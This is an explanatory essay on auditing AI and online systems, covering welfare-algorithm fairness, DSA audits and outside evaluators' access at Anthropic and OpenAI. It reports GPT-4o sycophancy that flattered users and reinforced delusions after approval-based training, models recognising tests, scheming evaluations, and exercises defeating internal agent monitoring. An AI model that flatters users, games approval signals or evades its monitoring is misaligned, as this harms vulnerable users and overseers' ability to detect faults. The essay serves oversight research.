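Error rates give every wrongful flag the same weight, but people who have been investigated know how much harm an investigation can do. In autumn 2021, Amsterdam began consulting the Participation Council, a 15-member body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. At the council's urging, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. Henk Kroon, an advocate outside the council, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls", which would make mistakes harder to correct. A reviewer could test this concern by measuring how long wrongly flagged applicants take to clear their names.

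The council also objected to the whole project. In March 2022, it wrote that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. There is some support for this in the arithmetic. At that rate, a model that flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 5% of the others will flag 24 applicants who committed fraud and about 49 who did not, out of every 1,000. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so a larger share of its flags could have been justified. But comparing groups would not reveal whether a model is disproportionate, because it could be so even with equal error rates for every group.

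The city went ahead with the pilot anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed it, thought the council would never have fully supported the idea and that there was "too much emotion" in the group. Affected people can be wrong about how a model works, and a council of 15 cannot speak for some 35,000 welfare recipients. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory.

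A reviewer should therefore treat what people report as evidence to check, and consult them before choosing which groups to compare and which measure to use. In their housing pilot, Kim and colleagues interviewed no one from the affected communities. Amsterdam did not check whether its model was unfair to parents, although nearly 35,000 parents had recently been falsely accused of fraud in a national scandal over childcare benefits. An easy way to find out which groups to compare would have been to ask welfare recipients what kinds of people investigators tended to suspect.

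## How can a review detect harms spread across society?

When a welfare office wrongly investigates someone, a reviewer can compare the dated record of that decision with others. There is no such record for a teenager who sleeps badly after months of watching videos late at night. The app made thousands of choices about what to show next, and each one may look harmless. The effect can take longer to appear than a review lasts, and by then exams or trouble at home may also have contributed.

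Harms to public debate, elections and work can be even harder to detect, because there may be no unaffected group to compare with. If large numbers of AI-written posts make people trust the news less, people who never use AI will see those posts too. Reviewers can't rerun an election without the fake videos that voters saw. A freelance translator can lose clients because the clients switched to AI, because a competitor used AI to cut prices, or because the economy slowed.

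### What each method can show

| Method | What the reviewer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment before release: staff and affected people list ways the system could do harm | Which harms are plausible and what to measure | Whether any of them will happen |
| Test accounts: the reviewer poses as different users and records what the system shows them | How the system treats such accounts, and the effect of any one detail the reviewer changes, such as age | How many real people see the same things, and what happens to them |
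| Donated data: volunteers hand over their viewing or chat history | What real people saw or wrote | Whether people who didn't volunteer had the same experience |
| Staggered rollout: the company gives a new version to randomly chosen users first | The new version's effect on whatever the company measures | Slow effects, and effects on people outside the trial |
| Incident database: people report harms they have seen or suffered | That a kind of harm occurs, and roughly how | How often it occurs, since many incidents go unreported |
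| Survey: the reviewer asks people about their use and their lives | How common a problem is, and whether heavy users have it more often | Whether heavy use caused the problem or the reverse |

An impact assessment is most useful if it leads someone to take measurements before the release, because nobody can go back for them afterwards.

Of these methods, only the staggered rollout can directly test whether a new version changed people's lives, but it needs a very large number of users when the harm is rare. If a new version raised the share of users who have a mental-health crisis in a given month from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000, a reviewer would need about 1.6 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Yet the same increase would mean 50,000 more crises a month among 500 million people, which is how many used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according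 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A large company could run such a trial, but it usually knows only what people do in the app, not whether they had a crisis. The trial will also understate any harm that spreads to the comparison group, as false news does when users share it.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI ran a small trial of a new version of ChatGPT and drew the wrong conclusion from it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, made it too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

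Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experts who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on the experts' impressions alone.

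The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals showed that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated. But people often like flattery, so their approval was a poor measure of whether the update was good for them. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for this version, and its A/B tests use the same ratings as a measure of success. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval, so this test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

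A reviewer could have treated the disagreement between the experts and the scores as an inconsistency and looked for its cause, for example by describing the same terrible business plan to both versions and comparing their replies.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was indirect or relied on testers' judgement. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. As with a sign-off rule, a reviewer could ask for an example of a release that these promises have delayed.

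*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from May 2025, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentary argues that this had been happening for a while and that the GPT-4o update made it much worse. Its author also wanted to know how often this happens, which a collection of such stories cannot show.

### Counting a rare harm

A company can estimate how often a harm occurs by having a program search its conversations. Suppose the chatbot encourages a delusion in 1,000 of a million conversations (0.1%). Suppose also that the program flags 90% of those conversations (its sensitivity, or true positive rate) and wrongly flags 1% of the others (its false positive rate, which makes its specificity 99%).

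| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. Someone who took the flags at face value would report that 1.1% of conversations were harmful, about eleven times the true rate. In principle, a reviewer can correct for the false alarms:

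true rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But the reviewer has to know the false positive rate almost exactly. If they thought it was 0.9% instead of 1%, their estimate would be 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If they thought it was 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero.

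It is safer to have people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 500 and confirm 41, or 8.2%, about 893 of all the flags are correct (95% confidence interval roughly 650 to 1,200). Dividing 893 by the sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of about 990 harmful conversations in total.

The detector's sensitivity is harder to check because missed cases are so rare. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing, up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations could still be harmful. That would be nearly 1,000 missed cases, which would double the total. Reviewers can get a better estimate by reading more of the conversations that the detector scored just below its cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, and then giving each of those less weight in the calculation.

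Readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless conversations that the detector flags, they will add about 200 false cases to the estimate. Having two people read each conversation separately helps show how often this happens. The company should count users as well as conversations, because 1,000 harmful conversations could involve 1,000 people or 30 people who come back every day.

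### Prevalence and cause

Even an exact count of users in distress does not show that a chatbot caused their distress. Suppose 0.1% of users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. The chatbot may have made some of them worse, but people already in distress may also turn to it because it is free and available at any hour. The reviewer would need to know how many of these users would have had the same thoughts if they had not used the chatbot.

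Randomly assigning users to the old or new version of a chatbot gives better evidence of whether an update causes harm. Suppose 0.13% of users mention suicidal thoughts to the new version and 0.10% to the old one, in groups large enough to rule out chance. The new version caused this difference in what people wrote. It may have made more people suicidal, or its warmer tone may have led more people to confide in it, which could even have helped them. Surveying both groups outside the app could help distinguish these explanations. If the rates were equal, the update would probably not be the cause of any harm, but the chatbot could still be harmful because both groups used it.

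Some findings don't require proof that the model caused harm. If a user describes a plan for suicide and the model praises it, the reply is a fault whatever the user does next. A reviewer can report how often the model replies this way without settling how those replies affect users.

### Systemic risks under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to look for harms spread across society. Under Article 34, these companies must assess "systemic risks" every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. The assessment must also cover the features that could contribute to these risks. X's *DSA Risk Assessment summary report* (2025) lists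 these features as recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices. Article 35 then requires companies to take measures to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains.

The auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. An auditor who gives anything less than "positive" must recommend improvements, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a company did. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second-round reports for 23 services, which companies published in late 2025.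 Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual obligations were negative. KPMG carries out some of these audits itself.

The auditors found more failures where the law is specific. In 43% of the reports, they gave a negative conclusion on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Only 5% were negative on the main duty to assess systemic risks, and 9% on the duty to reduce them. The gap probably reflects how easily auditors can check each duty rather than how well platforms perform it. An auditor can check whether a notice went out, but there is no agreed standard for how much harm to public debate is too much. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on systemic risk partly to the broad and subjective interpretation of the relevant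 articles, and says auditors and companies need more guidance.

Critics think auditors have been too cautious. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures and paperwork. The Act requires a company to assess risks before launching a new feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on them. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when this rule applies, and so avoided judging whether a particular feature should have been assessed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* adds that the first assessments and audits largely neglected the role of platform design and were vague about data, metrics and methods. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether a safeguard reduced any harm.

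### X's two auditors

In the first round, only FTI Consulting, the auditor of the social network X, gave negative conclusions on risk management. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data risks but did not provide it. X also had a policy of leaving more borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X treated this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to also consider the risk of leaving the posts up.

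FTI's report, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), contains other findings that a review of paperwork could easily miss. X appeared to treat accounts with many followers or "verified" status differently from those of ordinary users. FTI also could not get enough evidence to judge whether X handled reports of illegal content promptly and objectively.

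X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the European Commission, which enforces these rules, was still investigating the company. It then hired another auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is already investigating. The group says this is because the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The group's reason has some merit, but FTI reached conclusions about X during the same investigation, so auditors can reach conclusions while an investigation is open.

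In the report that X (2025) published, BDO declined to judge ten provisions, including the main ones on assessing and reducing systemic risks. It gave no negative conclusion on any of the others, but its overall opinion was "negative" because of those ten. A financial auditor would not give an adverse opinion because of missing evidence. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram also faced many open investigations and gave no overall opinion. Someone comparing only the overall opinions might think BDO had found more wrong.

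The Commission has meanwhile investigated harms that auditors declined to judge. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to identify the risks of addictive features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and had not taken proportionate measures against them, according to *The Commission takes the lead*, an article by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction" of its platform. In July, the Commission announced a similar finding against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). The auditors of all three services had given no opinion on systemic risk in the first round of audits. In the second round, one auditor did give a platform a negative conclusion partly because of infinite scroll, but under the article on manipulative design.

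X will have less freedom to ignore the next recommendations it receives. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, and its *Commission accepts X's action plan* says that an independent auditor will check X's fixes and that X must fully implement any recommendations.

### The 2026 reports

Companies have published most of the third round's reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a disagreement between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI, about what counts as protecting minors. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

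The new risk assessments cover AI more than earlier ones did. Google added the risk that people use AI when thinking about suicide and the risk that they form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated the problem as one of images made elsewhere. X is itself under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok. An auditor who accepted X's description of the risk could overlook Grok.

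TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. As with the flagged conversations, the total is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many labels were wrong and how many AI-generated videos were missed.

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which brought it under these special rules (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and hire an auditor. The auditor may first have to decide how much of ChatGPT counts as a search engine, since a user can ask for train times and for advice on whether to leave a marriage in the same conversation.

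## How do access and independence affect what is found and reported?

European law requires OpenAI to give the auditor who reviews ChatGPT's systemic risks access to its data and premises. Most reviewers of AI models have no such right. They see what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer usually has some say over what they publish. A fault can therefore stay hidden because the reviewer could not see it, or because the reviewer saw it but could not publish it.

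### Matching access to faults

| Access | Faults it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Contradictions, and conclusions that do not follow from the evidence given | Whether the stated facts are true |
| Use of the model | Failures that the reviewer can trigger, such as a filter that rewording defeats | Why the model failed, and how unreleased models behave |
| Model internals, raw reasoning and training data | Signs that a model recognises tests, memorised answers, training that rewarded bad behaviour | Whether staff act on warnings |
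| Company records | Skipped sign-offs, gaps in monitoring, private estimates that differ from public ones | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Pressure, disagreement, and doubts that never reached a document | Whether the accounts are accurate, unless records confirm them |

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a reviewer can learn from private documents. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration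 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Although the public statement was not false, readers could not tell from the public version how close Anthropic thought it was to its own threshold.

Reviewers can find other faults only by attacking a system from inside the company. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Someone with access only to a public chatbot could not have run these tests, because the monitoring covers agents that a company's own staff use.

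When evaluators get access also affects what they can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the argument because it would be one of the organisations to get that access, but the break-in is a good example.

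Reviewers do not always need deep access. METR learned about the miscounted survey answer by sending Anthropic written questions. A sensible reviewer works out what evidence could show that a claim is wrong, asks for it, and reports any refusal.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor depends heavily on information from the company and is mostly limited to judging a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At AAL-3, the auditor would make still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything material.

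In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as "the peak of current practices in AI". They recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The gap between AAL-2 and AAL-4 is larger than it may seem, because AAL-4 requires the auditor to rule out deception by the company. Someone may have selected or altered the company records that a reviewer reads. Interviews make deception harder, since more people have to keep the same story straight, but they cannot rule it out. For that, the auditor would need evidence that the company could not have tampered with, such as a reliable independent record of what its computers had been doing.

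More time presumably helps reviewers at every level of access, but it cannot replace access. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it and still could not establish which systems it covered, something an informed employee could have told them quickly.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about six person-months, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for analysing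 the data.

Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models, and it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

The access still changed the analysis. METR learned when each Anthropic model became available to most of the company's staff, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. Outsiders have to use launch dates, which can be months later.

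METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

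These numbers alone only weakly support the conclusion "about twice as fast". Most but not all of the team reached it, partly because of other evidence, much of which they could not publish.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI's share matters because Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubling caused by AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the earlier rate. For AI alone to have doubled it, the総 pace would have to be 2.25 times the earlier rate, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below that. However, researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure.

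The interviews and records also helped METR discount a higher estimate from informal polls on the company's internal Slack, where staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where Anthropic had redacted material and whether a conclusion depended on it. The redactions listed in METR's published table covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

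METR had earlier developed four criteria for judging redactions, which it applied when Anthropic removed passages from its own sabotage reports:

- Scope is how much the company removed, and of what kind.
- Justification is whether the reason it gave in public is a good one.
- The balancing test asks whether the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing.
- Materiality is whether the missing text bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

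The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR, which reviewed the report, accepted the label "intellectual property protection" for four of them, though it noted that one contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic justified the fifth on grounds of public safety, and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

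By the same criteria, the November redactions look much worse. They were wide in scope and, by METR's own account, material. Anthropic's reason, that the information could help other developers move faster, is serious, but it is hard to judge from outside whether it justifies the redactions. Anthropic also edited the reviewer's report in November, whereas in the earlier case it edited its own report and METR commented on the edits.

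A company can avoid the criteria for redactions by leaving evidence out of a report from the start, and a reviewer who checks only the redactions will find no problem. Anthropic's February section on automated research had no redactions for METR to judge, yet it relied substantially on internal tests and surveys that readers could not see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to exclude them.

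Narrowing a review can hide more than redacting it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the review, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, but there was no finding to publish or redact.

### From veto to redaction

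Developers used to have more control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's model GPT-5 before it could be published. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said that the removals did not affect the conclusions or the tone, and that company review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as formal oversight. METR had been similarly modest about its role before, saying in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

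As late as October 2026, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its section on misalignment, though it did not. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact facts but could not stop METR from stating its main conclusions.

A company's veto over publication can hide damning reviews. If ten reviews take place and companies block the three damning ones, the public sees seven favourable reviews and may not know that the others existed. A veto does damage even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer who expects one has a reason to soften the text. If a company can only redact, the public at least learns the verdict and that something is missing, but an unlimited right to redact can leave a verdict that nobody is able to check.

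### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic began providing this access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of some sensitive findings.

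OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Two of them published their terms, which can be compared with those of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
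| Access | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic may redact non-public information | Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |

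Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. Suppose Transluce finds a new form of deception in an unreleased model and none in the released ones. Its public report could describe only the released models, and a reader might reasonably be reassured. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can also take disputes to it. A committee with the full text and some authority over the company may do more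 good than an incomplete public report, if it is willing to act.

Limited contact with staff is another weakness. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage the employees assessors most want to hear from. Von Arx also objected that "Nobody has access to internal Slack". At Anthropic, the company's own model had access to internal chat, among other sources, when it reported that senior staff disagreed about the misalignment rating.

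OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

Reviewers who have access to find a fault do not always have access to check the repair. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the agent-monitoring weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

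### The case for confidentiality

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information is kept from the public because it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators are meant to make up for this secrecy by examining the evidence in private and publishing their reasoned conclusions.

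Another argument for the November redactions is one that even Anthropic's critics should take seriously, since many of them fear that AI is advancing too fast. If METR had published what speeds up Anthropic's research, other developers could have copied it, and everyone might have moved faster. Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. The two attacks on METR's systems in spring 2026 apparently exposed nothing sensitive, but METR considered them near-misses.

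Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued the opposing case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that outside investigators should produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because companies do not yet make claims about the loss of control over AI that are precise enough for anyone to verify. In her view, publication would let companies learn safety methods from one another, which they mostly do through public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. It would also let scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid progress, join the debate about standards, and help readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, which they cannot do from a verdict alone.

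Her argument about shared safety methods applies less to the material Anthropic removed, since a competitor would learn more about speed than about safety from estimates of algorithmic progress. But her point about judging the evaluators applies fully. METR's headline estimate depends on evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations, and nobody else can try a different interpretation.

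The two sides might agree more easily on who else could read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment, but urged Congress to obtain the full report. In Britain, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information because the material was too sensitive. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

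The refusal weakens Anthropic's case. The risk that competitors will read a public report does not justify withholding its contents from every public body, although a parliamentary committee may well be a poor place to store trade secrets. A small group of cleared specialists whom neither Anthropic nor METR chose could read the evidence and say whether they agree.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who pays

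When Amodei promised embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison because a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw from the audit.

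The November assessment had a conflict of interest. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, though a rule against job talks during a review would be simpler. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

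METR is under less financial pressure than an ordinary auditor. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. But it still needs access that only the companies can give, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Depending on access can put much the same pressure on an evaluator as depending on fees.

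The best experimental evidence on such pressure comes from factory audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, large polluting plants had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had independent engineers repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors partly according to accuracy.

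Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was about 59%. Many of their false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations.

This experiment is an uncertain guide to AI assurance for several reasons. The researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. An engineer can check a chimney reading by repeating it, but competent people can honestly disagree about the same evidence on automated research. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the rules, so honest reports had consequences. Finally, random assignment requires a pool of interchangeable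 auditors, and only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier model.

The repeated measurements may be the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests, or reread a random tenth of its transcripts, and publish how often it disagreed. Companies could also pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator, so that no company pays its evaluator directly. This would not guarantee access unless the fund, or a law, could also compel companies to grant it.

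Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on a company they evaluate or hold equity in it. One of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, also partners with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture is large enough not to depend on any one partner, but its position differs from that of a nonprofit that takes no fee.

### What companies have to do

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the Accord does not specify who qualifies. A company could meet the pledge by working with METR, with an accounting firm that has never tested a model, or with a start-up that depends on the company's fees. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

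Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception means that companies can legally skip outside tests because of the current shortage of evaluators. The commitment also covers only tests of models, which are much narrower than a review of the company. Large online platforms, by contrast, must undergo a yearly audit of their duties under the Digital Services Act.

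California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved, but the Act does not require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports.

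Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, a body to audit the auditors, and audit requirements in government purchasing. Their co-authors include staff of Transluce, Apollo Research, METR, the product-testing firm UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up. Many of these organisations would gain work or influence if governments adopted the proposals. This does not make the proposals wrong, and the people who know most about evaluating AI tend to work for organisations that do it. But accreditation can also protect established firms from competition, especially if they write the entry requirements. Under the proposals, the government would give final approval to the standards, and the supervising body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

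## How many faults do reviews miss?

When a review reports no faults, the system may have none, or the reviewer may have overlooked them. Readers usually can't tell which from the report alone. They need to know the reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of real faults the reviewer fails to report. They also need to know how many reported faults are false alarms, because a reviewer could get a miss rate of zero by calling everything a fault.

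Researchers can estimate a miss rate by planting faults in a system and counting how many a reviewer finds. They can also have a second team repeat a review and compare what each team found, or track which faults emerge after a review. Tracking is slow and gives only a minimum number of missed faults, because some never come to light. Anthropic's first search of test transcripts missed an incident, which the company discovered only because staff later had to assemble transcripts for METR. Researchers also have to establish that each fault found later was already present during the review.

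### Comparing two teams

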